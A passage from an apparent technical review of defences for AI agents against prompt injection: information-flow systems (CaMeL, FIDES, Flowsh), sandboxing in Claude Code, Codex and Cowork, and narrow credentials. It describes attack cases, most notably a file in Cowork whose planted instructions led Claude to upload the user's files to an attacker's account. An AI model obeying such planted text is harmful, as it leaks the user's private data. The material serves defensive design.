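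Researchers have mostly tested these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated work in email, banking, travel and the messaging service Slack. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises CaMeL's result there as eliminating nearly all injection attacks with comparable task performance. Later tests found a larger drop in task performance. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran five models on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

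They also adapted AgentDojo for teams of agents, in which one agent delegates work to others. Attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL and in 0.2% when every agent used it. In all the remaining successes, one agent had placed untrusted data inside an instruction to another, and the second agent treated the whole instruction as trusted. The researchers' extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately and reduced the attack success rate to 0.0%. Its task completion rate on AssetOpsBench was 3.2 points lower than that of CaMeL alone.

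Individual models differed widely from the average. Without CaMeL, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none succeeded against GPT-5.5. For GPT-5.5, the benchmark therefore measured a loss of usefulness and no gain in security. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might have succeeded, and the competition results make this likely. A developer using CaMeL with a very strong model would therefore be accepting a known loss of usefulness to protect against attacks the benchmark does not contain.

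*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes a more flexible system called FIDES. Its planner chooses one tool call at a time. The planner can read trusted results, but FIDES stores untrusted ones in variables. Software checks each proposed call against the labels of everything the planner has read. In AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, an unprotected agent completed 70% to 99% of tasks, depending on the environment, and allowed 152 injections, while FIDES completed 41% to 59% and allowed none.

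Most of this loss comes from hiding data from the planner. With the policy checks turned off, FIDES still completed only 50% to 65% of tasks, and turning them on lowered completion by another 4.5 to 16.2 percentage points. Once the policy applies, however, hiding data helps the agent complete more tasks. When Costa and colleagues applied the same policy to the ordinary agent, it also stopped every injection but completed about 8 percentage points fewer tasks than FIDES on average. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's advantage grew to 16 points. Without the policy, FIDES let 21 injections through, because the planner could open the variables and act on what it read.

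*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) extends CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The privileged model writes the entire plan, with a branch for each situation it expects, before anything looks at the screen. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the paper reports keeping up to 57% of a frontier model's performance when a task counts as solved if any of five plans succeeds, and 28% with one plan.

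Two weaknesses remain in these designs. First, an attacker who can influence what the quarantined model reports may be able to direct the agent into the wrong branch of a legitimate plan. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes COBRA, a system that gives each branch its own permitted tools and destinations so that taking the wrong branch does less harm.

The second weakness is that labels can miss an untrusted document's influence on a value. Suppose a program sets `send` to "yes" only if an untrusted document contains a certain word. A simple tracker labels the value as trusted because it comes from the program, even though the document's contents determined whether it was set. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis of agent defences, shows that labels that ignore such conditions are not enough for every plan. CaMeL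 has a strict mode meant to fix this, but Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that the interpreter they built on can miss some of these dependencies.

### Checking the plan before it runs

When an agent writes its plan in advance, someone can check it before any command runs. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) calls this variant plan-validate-execute. A planner writes the steps, a verifier inspects them, and an executor carries them out. If the verifier finds a fault, the planner or a separate refiner corrects it. The verifier can be a person, another model, a set of rules or a program that analyses code. The paper advises giving a model verifier a different prompt, persona or underlying model from the planner's, so that it is less likely to repeat the planner's mistakes.

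For a shell agent, a verifier might use a simple rule to reject any plan that deletes files outside the project folder. This would catch honest mistakes and harmful requests from users, which the six patterns mostly do not address. But the verifier cannot check data that has not been read yet, so it may approve a step that moves "the files marked yes" before the marked files have been identified.

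Users can review short plans, but few would read a long one carefully before every task. The plans for Foerster and colleagues' screen-operating agents averaged 213 lines, with about 40 branches, and roughly half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that would not run on a given attempt. Automatic checking is more promising for plans this long. *CaMeLoT* adds it to CaMeL using temporal logic, a way of stating rules about the order of events.

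### When each command depends on the last

The main objection to these designs is that much shell work cannot be planned in advance. A programmer runs the tests, reads the error message, opens the file it mentions and only then decides what to change. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most of CaMeL's failures on legitimate tasks occurred because the need for another action became clear only after a tool had returned its result, and the fixed program had no step for it. Letting the planner read the result and write a new plan would solve the problem, but if the result is untrusted, the new plan no longer has the original guarantee.

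Costa and colleagues make the objection more precise. They call a task data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls and the same final response would solve it whatever the data turned out to be, and data-dependent otherwise. By their count, only 5% of AgentDojo's general office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks are data-dependent, compared with about 43% for banking and Slack. They did not classify shell tasks, but debugging tasks would presumably be mostly data-dependent.

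A planner often needs only a small piece of information. To decide whether to create a calendar event, for example, it needs to know whether an email contains a meeting request, and a quarantined model can answer yes or no. Costa and colleagues accept that the answer is still untrusted, but consider a single yes or no unlikely to carry an injection. A coding agent could similarly ask which file in a list an error comes from. This works for questions the developer or planner can anticipate, but an unfamiliar error may raise a question that neither anticipated.

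*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) criticises CaMeL and FIDES for building the split between two models into their architecture, which it considers too rigid. A newer approach lets an agent read a command's output and choose the next command freely, and restricts only the effects. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *Flowsh*, built a shell that works this way. Flowsh does not try to predict what a command will do. It runs the command in a sandbox, records which files it opens and which sites it contacts, and calculates a label for the result:

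label of command = label of conversation ⊔ labels of files opened ⊔ labels of sites contacted

The symbol ⊔ means that the combined label keeps every restriction. If any input is untrusted, the result is untrusted. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one file, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read anything made from both.

Flowsh holds a command's file changes in a temporary layer until the command finishes, then applies them if the policy allows and otherwise asks the user. For example, an agent that has read an untrusted web page can still edit ordinary project files, but it needs approval to change a file whose commands run automatically. Flowsh checks network requests before they leave because they can't be recalled. In the tests, a request could go ahead if everything that influenced it was trusted or if the destination was allowed to read the data. Flowsh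 also stores its trust and access labels with the files, so an agent that opens a downloaded document a week later is still under the same restrictions.

Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh with the model GPT-6.2 Sol on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 shell tasks, and on 17 office and coding tasks of their own. The attack tests made the worst-case assumption that once an injection reached the model, the attacker controlled everything the model wrote. The table shows the results when no one was available to approve anything. The standard sandbox protected important settings files and allowed access only to commonly used sites, while the strict one made all files read-only and allowed access only to package repositories. "Agent-level labels" describes a system that labels the agent's conversation but assumes the worst about every shell command.

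| Defence | Terminal-Bench runs completed | Office and coding runs completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9% | 94.1% | 51 of 51 |
| Standard sandbox | 64.8% | 76.5% | 3 of 39 |
| Strict sandbox | 2.2% | 47.1% | 0 of 39 |
| Agent-level labels | 21.3% | 35.3% | 0 of 32 |
| Flowsh | 61.8% | 58.8% | 0 of 40 |

Flowsh completed the most tasks in both sets among the defences that stopped every attack. The Terminal-Bench figure is good evidence against the claim that shell work and firm guarantees are incompatible, although it probably understates how much the policy interferes with tasks. Terminal-Bench contains no attacks, and Kim and colleagues labelled its files as trusted and public, so the policy had less to block than it would on a machine with private files and strangers' documents.

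Allowing Flowsh to ask for approval raised its completion rate to 67.8% on Terminal-Bench and 88.2% on the other tasks. It asked about 0.4 times per completed Terminal-Bench task, compared with 9.7 times for an unrestricted agent that had to ask whenever it could not guarantee safety. These figures assume a perfect reviewer who refuses every attack and accepts everything else. Flowsh also took 17% to 34% longer per task than the unrestricted agent. It cannot keep a program such as a web server running between commands, and this caused 21 of its 86 Terminal-Bench failures when approvals were available.

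Flowsh lost usefulness mainly on office and coding tasks that involved both untrusted and private data. With no approvals, it completed 6 of 27 runs of these tasks, compared with all 18 runs of tasks that used only trusted data and all 6 that combined untrusted and public data. The samples are small, but they suggest that restricting the actions of an agent that reads strangers' text would reduce its usefulness much less if the developer can keep private files away from it.

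## Enclosing the commands in a sandbox

A sandbox is the most direct way to keep private files away from an agent that reads untrusted text. The model can propose any command, and the operating system or a virtual machine limits which files and network destinations it can reach. The agent does not have to plan its commands in advance, so a sandbox suits debugging and other work in which each command depends on the output of the previous one.

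### Why the cause does not matter

To open a file or send data, a program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the central part of the operating system. A sandbox takes effect at this point, and the kernel blocks access to a forbidden file whether the command came from a model that misread the folder layout, instructions hidden in a web page, or a deceived user, as in Anthropic's internal exercise.

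Rules that inspect the text of a command are less dependable than a sandbox. Claude Code has both kinds of control. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, permission rules check the command before it runs, while the operating system restricts the running process, whatever the command turns out to do. For example, if a permitted `find` command deletes files, it can delete them only in folders it is allowed to write to.

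A sandbox also works regardless of how good the model is. Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, considers this especially important for people who use small or cheap models, which make more mistakes and are more vulnerable to prompt injection.

The other main benefit is that the agent can work with fewer interruptions. Claude Code originally asked the user to approve every file change, shell command and network connection. Anthropic then added a sandbox in which the agent runs largely without asking, and reports that permission prompts fell by 84%. The figure is the company's own, and it doesn't measure accidents. But fewer prompts probably help safety too, since users can give more attention to those that remain.

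Kim and colleagues' tests of Flowsh provide some outside evidence about attacks. The standard sandbox in those tests stopped most attacks but also considerably reduced the number of tasks completed.

### How the limits work

The harness has the operating system start each command with reduced permissions, and every program that the command starts inherits them. OpenAI's *Sandbox* gives version control tools, package managers and test runners as examples of such programs. If a test suite starts a package manager that runs an installation script, all of them remain under the same limits, so the harness does not have to predict what any of them will do.

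Sandboxes usually set separate limits on reading and writing files. A coding agent needs to read the compilers and libraries installed across the machine, but it can do most of its writing in the workspace, the folder that holds the current project. Claude Code and Codex both work this way.

Some files in the workspace need further protection because other software will later run their contents outside the sandbox. For example, the version control program Git can run scripts stored in a project's `.git` folder. If a sandboxed command changed one of these scripts, the script would run with the user's full permissions the next time the user saved a version of the project. Codex therefore makes the `.git` folder and its own settings folders read-only, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Claude Code blocks changes to its settings files, Git's scripts and the files that a shell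 runs at start-up.

To limit network access, a sandbox must block direct connections and provide a controlled route out. On Linux, Claude Code runs each command in a separate network environment with no outside connection. On a Mac, the operating system blocks every connection except the one to Claude Code's proxy. The proxy runs outside the sandbox and checks the name of each requested site against the allowlist. Claude Code gives programs the proxy's address in environment variables, which are settings a program receives when it starts. A program that ignores these variables cannot connect, even to an approved site.

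File limits and network limits are not much use without each other. Anthropic points out that without network limits, a manipulated agent could send out any private key it can read, and that without file limits, it could alter the system to regain network access.

Secrets are safest outside the sandbox. Claude Code can "mask" an access key with a placeholder, as OpenAI's hosted environments do. To put the real key into a request, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic, which it does not do by default. When a key file is masked on Linux, a command can read a copy with the secret replaced, but on a Mac it cannot read the file at all, so a tool that depends on the file stops working.

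OpenAI's cloud version of Codex avoids the problem by splitting the work into two phases. The setup phase can use secrets and the network to install what the project needs. OpenAI removes the secrets before the agent starts, and the agent works offline unless the user has permitted internet access. This approach is simple and strong, but an agent that needs a key while it works must instead use a proxy like the one above or a credential with narrow permissions.

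### Comparing the enclosures

Developers can choose among operating-system sandboxes, containers, containers with gVisor, and virtual machines. Their strength depends mainly on how much of the host's kernel the agent's commands can reach.

An operating-system sandbox restricts ordinary processes on the user's own machine. On a Mac, Seatbelt applies a profile that lists what a process may do. Developers combine several tools on Linux. Bubblewrap gives a process its own restricted view of the files and network, seccomp blocks chosen system calls, and Landlock lets a program limit its own access to files. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, Codex uses bubblewrap and seccomp on Linux and keeps Landlock for systems where its usual method does not work.

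A container packages a program with the files it needs and gives it a separate view of files, processes and the network, but it still shares the host's kernel. *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* says the kernel has 40 million lines of code and treats every system call as a way into it. Containers on one host also share the kernel's file caches and network code, so a flaw in either can affect them all.

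gVisor reduces this exposure by placing a second, smaller kernel between the container and the host. The second kernel runs as an ordinary program and handles most system calls itself. A virtual machine goes further and gives the commands a complete kernel of their own on simulated hardware. An attacker who controls that kernel still has to break through the software that runs the virtual machine.

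| Enclosure | Separation from the host | Start-up cost | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | Host kernel enforces rules on each process | Very low | Uses the tools already on the machine, but some of them fail under the rules |
| Container | Separate view of files and processes, shared kernel | Low | Runs most Linux software, but starting further containers inside it is difficult |
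| Container with gVisor | A second kernel handles most system calls | Low | Programs that need unusual kernel features may fail |
| Virtual machine | Its own kernel and simulated hardware | Highest for a full machine | Runs almost any software made for its system, but needs hardware support and a way to share files |

The start-up column is only a rough ranking. Anthropic describes the overhead of its own systems in words, from a "low-latency" local sandbox to a full virtual machine boot. Small virtual machines called microVMs start faster than full ones, and *cc deep dive 12 lock him up* (2026) describes their start-up times as close to those of containers. A few seconds of start-up time hardly matter for a coding agent that keeps one machine running all afternoon, but they matter much more for a service that creates a new environment for every request.

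Compatibility can rule out an otherwise attractive sandbox. Agents that develop container-based software need to start their own containers, and Docker warns that starting them inside another container requires a privileged mode that greatly weakens isolation. Docker has an interest in the comparison because it sells microVMs as an alternative, but the technical point is sound. Sekaran and Selajev explain in *Docker Sandboxes vs. Containers* that each of Docker's microVMs has a private copy of the software that runs containers.

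On Linux, microVMs generally need KVM, a kernel feature for running virtual machines. Engineer's Codex's *What every dev should know about AI sandboxes* notes that many hosts do not offer it. Willison (2026) describes asking Claude to test a microVM product from inside Anthropic's cloud environment. The product could not start because the environment was itself a virtual machine and did not allow another one inside it.

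Developers can also combine enclosures, for example by running an operating-system sandbox inside a container. The inner sandbox may then need a weaker setting to start. Anthropic recommends this setting only where the container already provides the isolation the developer needs.

### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic uses a different enclosure for each of its three main agent products, depending partly on how much of the user's computer the agent needs to access.

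In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs the code it writes on Anthropic's servers, in a gVisor container whose files last for one session. The code cannot reach the user's computer, so the main task is to protect Anthropic's systems and isolate customers from one another. The possible damage is small, but the agent cannot keep a workspace between sessions or work on the user's local files.

Claude Code needs the user's files and tools, so it runs on the user's machine, sandboxed with Seatbelt or bubblewrap. Anthropic has published the sandbox's source code.

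Claude Cowork is a desktop agent for general office work, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that did not depend on users approving shell commands. The agent runs in a virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. The virtual machine can access only two folders on the user's computer, the one the user selects and a settings folder. The user's credentials stay in the host's password store, and the virtual machine receives a temporary token with limited permissions.

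Even a perfect virtual machine would not protect the selected folder, because the agent has to work there. Cowork therefore offers three levels of access to shared folders: read-only, read and write, and read and write without deletion. The third could stop the agent from deleting documents in a mistaken clean-up, although the agent might still overwrite them. Anthropic also warns developers to follow symbolic links (files that point to another location) before checking whether a path is permitted, because a link in an approved folder could lead outside it.

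In the first version of Cowork, the agent's control loop and the code it executed both ran inside the virtual machine. No outside program could exempt a command from the sandbox. Anthropic saw this as an advantage over Claude Code, where a process outside the sandbox decides whether each command runs in it. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork became unusable. Anthropic moved the loop outside and left code execution inside, so that Claude could still respond and help the user fix the fault. It judged the effect on security minimal because the virtual machine still restricts the code the agent runs.

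Anthropic also moved local MCP servers, programs that give an agent extra tools, out of the virtual machine. They were hard to audit inside it and tended to break when it was updated, and some needed to connect to databases on the host. Moving them probably weakened the boundary more than moving the loop did, because a tool on the host can do things that a sandboxed command cannot. Administrators now have to decide which of these servers to allow.

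Anthropic reviewed its incidents and found that established components such as gVisor and seccomp had been dependable, but software it had written around them had failed. The weakest part of Cowork's boundary was a custom network proxy. Developers who build a sandbox from mature parts should therefore spend most of their testing effort on the code that connects them.

### Keeping the agent outside

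Willison developed a similar separation with the AI research lab Prime Radiant, which released three prototypes in November 2026. He calls the pattern an external sandbox because the sandbox is outside the agent, though both can run on the same computer.

The user starts a sandbox and chooses which folders it can access and whether it can change them. The user then starts a coding agent on the host, and the agent sends each command to the sandbox through a local connection. The command runs in Linux, changes files in the shared folders and returns its output. Commands have no network access by default, but the user can turn on a proxy with an allowlist. The proxy also adds access keys to approved requests without revealing the keys to the commands or the agent.

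The prototypes use different enclosures but accept commands in the same form. One runs Linux in v86, a simulated PC that works in any recent version of the JavaScript runtime Node.js. The others use Apple's container software and QEMU, which emulates a whole computer. The agents Claude Code, Codex and Pi can work with any of the prototypes, so a developer can change the enclosure without changing the agent.

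The v86 version is easy to install, but simulation is slow. Willison (2026) found that a minimal Linux system in v86 typically took 10 to 30 seconds to boot in a web browser. The Prime Radiant prototype runs outside the browser, so its timing may differ.

Willison also considered running the whole agent inside the sandbox. He decided against it because an agent there can modify itself or its immediate surroundings, and because a boundary around the commands alone is clearer and easier to audit. O'Shei (2026) makes a related argument based on least privilege in *External sandboxes split agent reasoning from execution*. The agent needs to read the project to plan a change, but the code it runs doesn't need the user's private keys.

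Anthropic gives the opposite advice for Claude Code when it runs unattended. *Choose a sandbox environment* recommends putting the entire program in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's standalone sandbox, because several of Claude Code's tools would otherwise act directly on the host. The two positions are compatible if every tool sends its work to the external sandbox. Prime Radiant's instructions for Pi therefore turn off the agent's built-in tools. If even one file-editing tool stays active on the host, the sandbox restricts only some of the agent's actions, however strong it is.

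### Building a sandbox on Windows

When the engineer David Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, Codex had no sandbox on Windows, so users had to either approve nearly every command or allow them all. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen explains why three existing Windows mechanisms were unsuitable.

AppContainer provides strong isolation for apps whose access needs are known in advance. Codex's needs could not be listed in advance because it has to run shells, package managers and whatever other programs a task requires. Christodorescu and colleagues describe the same difficulty when they compare agents with phone apps.

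Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, can run almost any software. But Codex needs to work on the user's actual project with the user's own tools, and a new machine would not contain them. Windows Home editions also don't include Windows Sandbox.

The third mechanism, Mandatory Integrity Control, assigns levels of trust to programs and files and prevents a less trusted program from changing a more trusted file. OpenAI could have run Codex at the low level and given the project folder the same level, but then every other low-level program on the computer could have changed the project too.

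Wiesen's team built a prototype from smaller Windows features instead. They created an artificial identity for the sandbox and gave it permission to write to the project folder. Codex then started commands under a restricted token, a security record. Under this token, Windows allows a write only if both the real user and an identity on the token's restricted list have permission to make it. This limited writes precisely and did not need administrator rights.

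The prototype was much weaker at restricting network access. Windows Firewall generally needs administrator rights, so the team used environment variables to direct web traffic to an address where nothing was listening. They also made common remote-access commands fail immediately. These measures stopped many ordinary tools, but Wiesen calls them "advisory" because a program could ignore the variables and open its own connection. Even harmless programs with their own networking code do this.

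Claude Code also sets proxy variables, but on Linux and Mac the operating system blocks connections from any program that ignores them. On Windows, the prototype relied on the variables alone. A developer can test for this weakness by trying to connect from a program that does not use the proxy.

OpenAI eventually accepted having to ask the user for administrator rights once. Firewall rules could not target a restricted token, and rules for particular programs would have blocked Python for the user as well as the agent. The final design therefore creates two Windows accounts, and the firewall blocks only one of them from the network. Codex runs commands under the appropriate account and keeps the double check on writes.

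A new Windows account cannot read another user's personal folder, so the setup program has to grant the separate accounts read access to commonly used locations. Codex also could not reliably start restricted commands directly under a separate account, so the team wrote another program to do it. The earlier prototype remains available as a fallback with weaker network isolation.

### Current defaults

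The table shows how much sandboxing Claude Code and Codex provide by default when run locally. It is based on Claude Code's current documentation and the Codex documentation from mid-2026.

| Setting | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off until the user turns it on | On in the default permissions mode |
| Writing | Working folder and temporary folder, except protected files | Workspace and temporary folders, except protected folders |
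| Reading | Most of the machine, including files that hold credentials | Files almost anywhere |
| Network | Proxy with an empty allowlist; new sites usually need approval | Off |
| Native Windows | No sandbox | OpenAI's Windows sandbox |
| If the sandbox is unavailable | Commands run without it | Codex refuses policies it cannot enforce |
| Outside the sandbox | Built-in file and web tools, MCP servers, hooks | App connectors, MCP servers, browser and computer-use tools |

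Codex is the safer of the two by default, because a user who never reads the documentation still gets a sandbox. The last two rows are especially important for developers who plan to rely on either product.

If the system lacks a component that the sandbox requires, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox, which goes against the principle of fail-safe defaults. Its permission rules still apply, and administrators can change a setting so that the program exits instead. Administrators can also disable the feature that lets Claude retry a failed command outside the sandbox. In the normal interactive mode, the user must approve such a retry unless a standing rule already permits the command.

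Some tools run outside the sandbox, which can surprise users. If a user forbids sandboxed commands to read a file, Claude Code's Read tool can still open it unless a permission rule prevents this. The allowlist for commands likewise does not limit the tool that fetches web pages. Hooks, commands that Claude Code runs automatically at certain points, have the user's full access. OpenAI applies separate controls to the Codex tools in the table's last row.

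Wide read access is another weak point in both products. A sandboxed command in Claude Code can read stored credentials and inherits any secrets in the program's environment variables. Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to hide, so the user has to name each file and variable. The network limits make these secrets harder to send out, but a command can still print them, and its output goes to the model. Anthropic points out that isolation does not change what the model's provider receives.

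A sandbox also cannot protect against anything that runs before it starts. Anthropic received three reports of Claude Code acting on a project's files before the user had agreed to trust the folder, and fixed the problem by making Claude Code wait for the user's consent before reading the project's settings.

### What an allowed destination permits

Anthropic learned from an outside report about Cowork how much a single allowlist entry can permit. Cowork's virtual machine has to reach Anthropic's servers to function. A malicious file in the user's folder contained instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files and uploaded them to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because its destination was approved, and all the limits on the virtual machine worked as designed.

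Anthropic fixed the problem by adding a proxy inside the virtual machine. The proxy accepts requests to Anthropic's servers only if they carry the virtual machine's own token, and it blocks requests that would make the server fetch material from elsewhere. It had to be inside the virtual machine because the servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer.

Anthropic warns that permitting a broad domain such as `github.com` can also let private data leak out, since anyone can open an account there. A narrower rule would allow only the operations the task needs, but the proxy would then have to read the contents of each request. Claude Code's proxy can normally read only the site name supplied by the program making the request, so a program that gives a false name may be able to reach an unlisted site. Organisations that need more protection can use their own proxy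 to decrypt and inspect traffic.

OpenAI's *running codex safely* describes an intermediate network policy that the company's own staff use. It allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. This lets routine work continue, but someone still has to judge the unfamiliar domains, and the approved ones need the same scrutiny as Anthropic's servers did.

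A sandbox also needs to restrict access to local addresses. Databases and development tools on the same computer may accept commands without a password, and a command that can reach Docker's control channel effectively has access to the host. Claude Code and Codex both restrict access to local addresses by default.

Shared services can connect sandboxes that appear separate. Willison quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green on agents that influenced one another through a shared store of software packages. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends separate environments for users or workloads that must not share data. Developers should also separate the caches, or at least prevent agents from writing to them.

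A developer also has to confirm that the limits are in force. Willison describes three incidents that Anthropic found among 141,006 runs of its security evaluations. Anthropic and its partner had misunderstood each other, and the test environment had internet access although Claude had been told it did not. Claude then acted against real systems, believing they were part of the exercise. Both Anthropic and OpenAI document ways to check their sandboxes with test commands. Repeating these tests after every configuration change would be sensible, because an open connection causes no error that would reveal it.

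### What security staff can no longer see

Isolation can hide an agent from the people who supervise it. Many companies install endpoint detection software, which monitors programs on employees' computers for signs of an attack. Security teams at companies evaluating Cowork found that this software could detect a running virtual machine but could not inspect anything inside it.

Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs from Cowork afterwards, but acknowledges that these do not replace live monitoring. It advises developers of similar products to plan for this problem early. A company whose rules require continuous monitoring may not be able to use a sealed virtual machine until it can install a monitor inside.

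Commands in an operating-system sandbox run as ordinary processes on the host, so existing security software should still be able to observe them. This kind of sandbox offers weaker separation than a virtual machine, but some organisations may reasonably prefer a boundary they can monitor.

Records from outside the sandbox can fill part of the gap. In an external sandbox, the harness handles every command and its output, while the proxy handles every network request. Prime Radiant's prototypes log those requests. Codex can export a record of approval decisions and tool results if the user turns this on. Such records show which command the agent requested and where data went, but not everything that a program did inside the sandbox.

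### The temptation to widen access

A sandbox often fails gradually, as developers add exceptions that each seem reasonable. O'Shei describes this happening in projects that depend on local databases and internal network services. The agent cannot reach them from a minimal sandbox, so its tests fail, and developers permit one connection after another until little isolation remains. This is O'Shei's opinion rather than a measured result, but the agent in Kim and colleagues' strict sandbox could finish hardly any shell tasks, which suggests how strong the pressure to add exceptions could be.

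Anthropic's troubleshooting advice for Claude Code includes many such exceptions. Docker does not work in the sandbox. Most database programs do not use the proxy, so they cannot connect. Some command-line tools for cloud services fail on a Mac because they cannot verify the security of their connections. In each case, the user can tell Claude Code to run the command outside the sandbox, where it has no file or network limits.

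Such an exception may permit far more than the user intended. Suppose a developer excludes a test script from the sandbox because it needs a database. The exclusion applies to the script's name, so if the script is in the working folder, Claude can edit it and then run the edited version with the user's full access. A developer who needs the exception could keep the script where Claude cannot edit it and require approval for each run.

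If a tool fails because it cannot write to one folder, it is often enough for the user to permit that folder and keep the tool in the sandbox. In one mode, Claude Code can also allow access to a network destination for a single command and revoke it when the command ends. An automated reviewer, a model that evaluates proposed actions, considers the destination and the command together. Each later command needs a new request, so exceptions do not accumulate.

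Putting the missing dependencies inside the boundary is better still. A developer can build a container that includes the project's packages and a test database with invented data, so the agent can run the full test suite without reaching the company's real database. This takes more work to set up, and someone has to keep the container's contents up to date. Anthropic rates the setup effort for a custom container as medium to high, compared with minimal or low for its built-in sandbox.

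Organisations can also prevent users from widening the boundary. Claude Code lets administrators lock the list of network destinations, but users can still exclude commands from the sandbox in their personal settings, even when the administrator has made it mandatory. An organisation that wants a firm limit therefore has to run the whole agent in a container or virtual machine that it controls, and supply the tools that developers would otherwise run outside it.

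## Limiting credentials, tools and permitted commands

A sandbox protects the machine it runs on, but many agents also work on remote systems. Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why the company's website is slow, and the sandbox lets the agent connect to the site's servers. The sandbox usually cannot tell whether a request reads a log or deletes a database. The servers accept or reject each request based on the credential sent with it. If the credential permits only reading, they reject the deletion, whether the agent misunderstood its task or followed a stranger's instructions.

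The best argument for limiting an agent's credentials, tools and commands is that it cannot misuse authority it never had, so nobody has to recognise an attack or foresee a mistake. The limit still applies if the agent escapes the sandbox, unless it finds a stronger credential on the machine.

Developers can limit what an agent can do through its credentials, the tools that the harness offers, the design of individual commands, and rules about which commands may run. Protection generally weakens in that order, because a remote system enforces the limits of a credential, while a command rule depends on software interpreting a line of text correctly.

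### The agent's own identity

By default, an agent acts under its user's identity. GitHub's command-line program, `gh`, uses whatever login the developer has set up, so an agent that runs it can usually change any project the developer can. GitHub then records the agent's actions under the developer's name.

Microsoft's *least privilege for ai agents identity access and tool binding* (2026) recommends a separate account for each agent, with a named owner and an explicit purpose. The account's roles should suit the task and cover only the data and resources it requires, and the organisation should be able to trace what the agent did. Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's service for developing agents, has this built in. It creates an identity for each agent, and the roles assigned to that identity determine the agent's permissions. When the agent calls a tool, such as a storage service, Foundry issues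 an access token with a limited scope, so the developer does not have to put a password or key in the prompt or the agent's code.

Tokens should also expire quickly. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers can steal keys that organisations protect poorly, share among several agents or never change. A thief can then act under the agent's name, and monitoring software may classify the activity as normal. If a token covers one project and expires after an hour, a thief can access only that project, for at most an hour.

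When OpenAI's own staff use Codex, the company keeps the logins for Codex and its tool servers in the operating system's password store (OpenAI, 2026). It also ties Codex to the company's ChatGPT workspace so that company controls and logs apply. These measures protect the logins from theft, but they don't limit what a developer's GitHub or cloud account can do, so the developer has to narrow those permissions separately.

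On the local machine, the equivalent step is to run the agent under an ordinary user account instead of root, the Linux account with full control of the system. This may break tasks that install system software. *Permission Denied* (2026) introduces Boundary-Bench, which measures the effects of such restrictions by adding operating-system limits to an existing coding benchmark and comparing the agent's success and expense with those of an unrestricted agent. The mildest level removes only root privilege and leaves files and the network open, so a developer can see the effect of that one change.

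A credential can be only as narrow as the remote service's permission system allows. If the smallest role that can restart a server can also delete it, an agent with that role can do both. An agent that handles many kinds of task also tends to accumulate permissions for all of them, unless it gets a separate token for each task.

### The confused deputy

An agent with a separate identity may have more authority than the people or programs that send it requests. Someone who lacks a permission can then get the agent to use its own permission on their behalf. Security researchers call a program misused in this way a confused deputy, after a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy.

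The six agencies give the example of a company that lets an agent manage purchasing. The company grants it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and sends carefully worded requests that get the agent to change contracts and approve payments. In the records, these look like authorised actions by a trusted agent, which delays discovery.

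*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) describes language-model agents as especially prone to this problem because they act on text that may be hostile or ambiguous. The usual remedy is to check each action against the permissions of whoever requested it as well as the agent's own. An employee who cannot approve payments then cannot approve them through the agent either.

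This check helps less against prompt injection. If a user with payment rights asks the agent to read an invoice that contains instructions to pay a stranger, the software may treat the payment as that user's request. The agent's own permissions then have to be narrow enough to prevent the payment, for example because the token for reading invoices cannot make payments.

### Offering only the tools a task needs

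A harness can limit a model to a given list of tools by rejecting calls to any others. Iyer and Babu point out that an agent asked to summarise an email does not need tools for sending, forwarding or deleting messages. If the model has those tools when it reads an attacker's email, safety depends on the model refusing to use them.

The simplest method is to have a model choose the necessary tools before the task begins and remove the rest. Zhang and colleagues tested such a filter on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Across the four environments, the average attack success rate fell from 44.35% to 8.90%, but the average completion rate for ordinary tasks also fell, from 83.81% to 71.24%. (Their text gives 58.84% as the attack rate without a defence, but their results list that figure as the average share of tasks completed under attack.) Removing a tool also blocks its harmless uses, and the filter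 doesn't restrict how the remaining tools are used, so an attacker can still misuse them.

Iyer and Babu's system, risk-aware causal gating, reveals tools one step at a time. The developer records what each tool needs, what it produces and how risky it is. A risky tool also has a list of facts that a trusted step must establish before the tool appears. For example, if a user asks the agent to answer Dana's email about the budget, the software plans to search, read, draft and send, but it hides `send_email` until a trusted step has confirmed the recipient. If nothing trustworthy can confirm the recipient, the tool stays hidden and the software requests outside help.

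When several sequences would reach the goal, the software picks the one with the lowest score:

score = number of steps + λ × total risk

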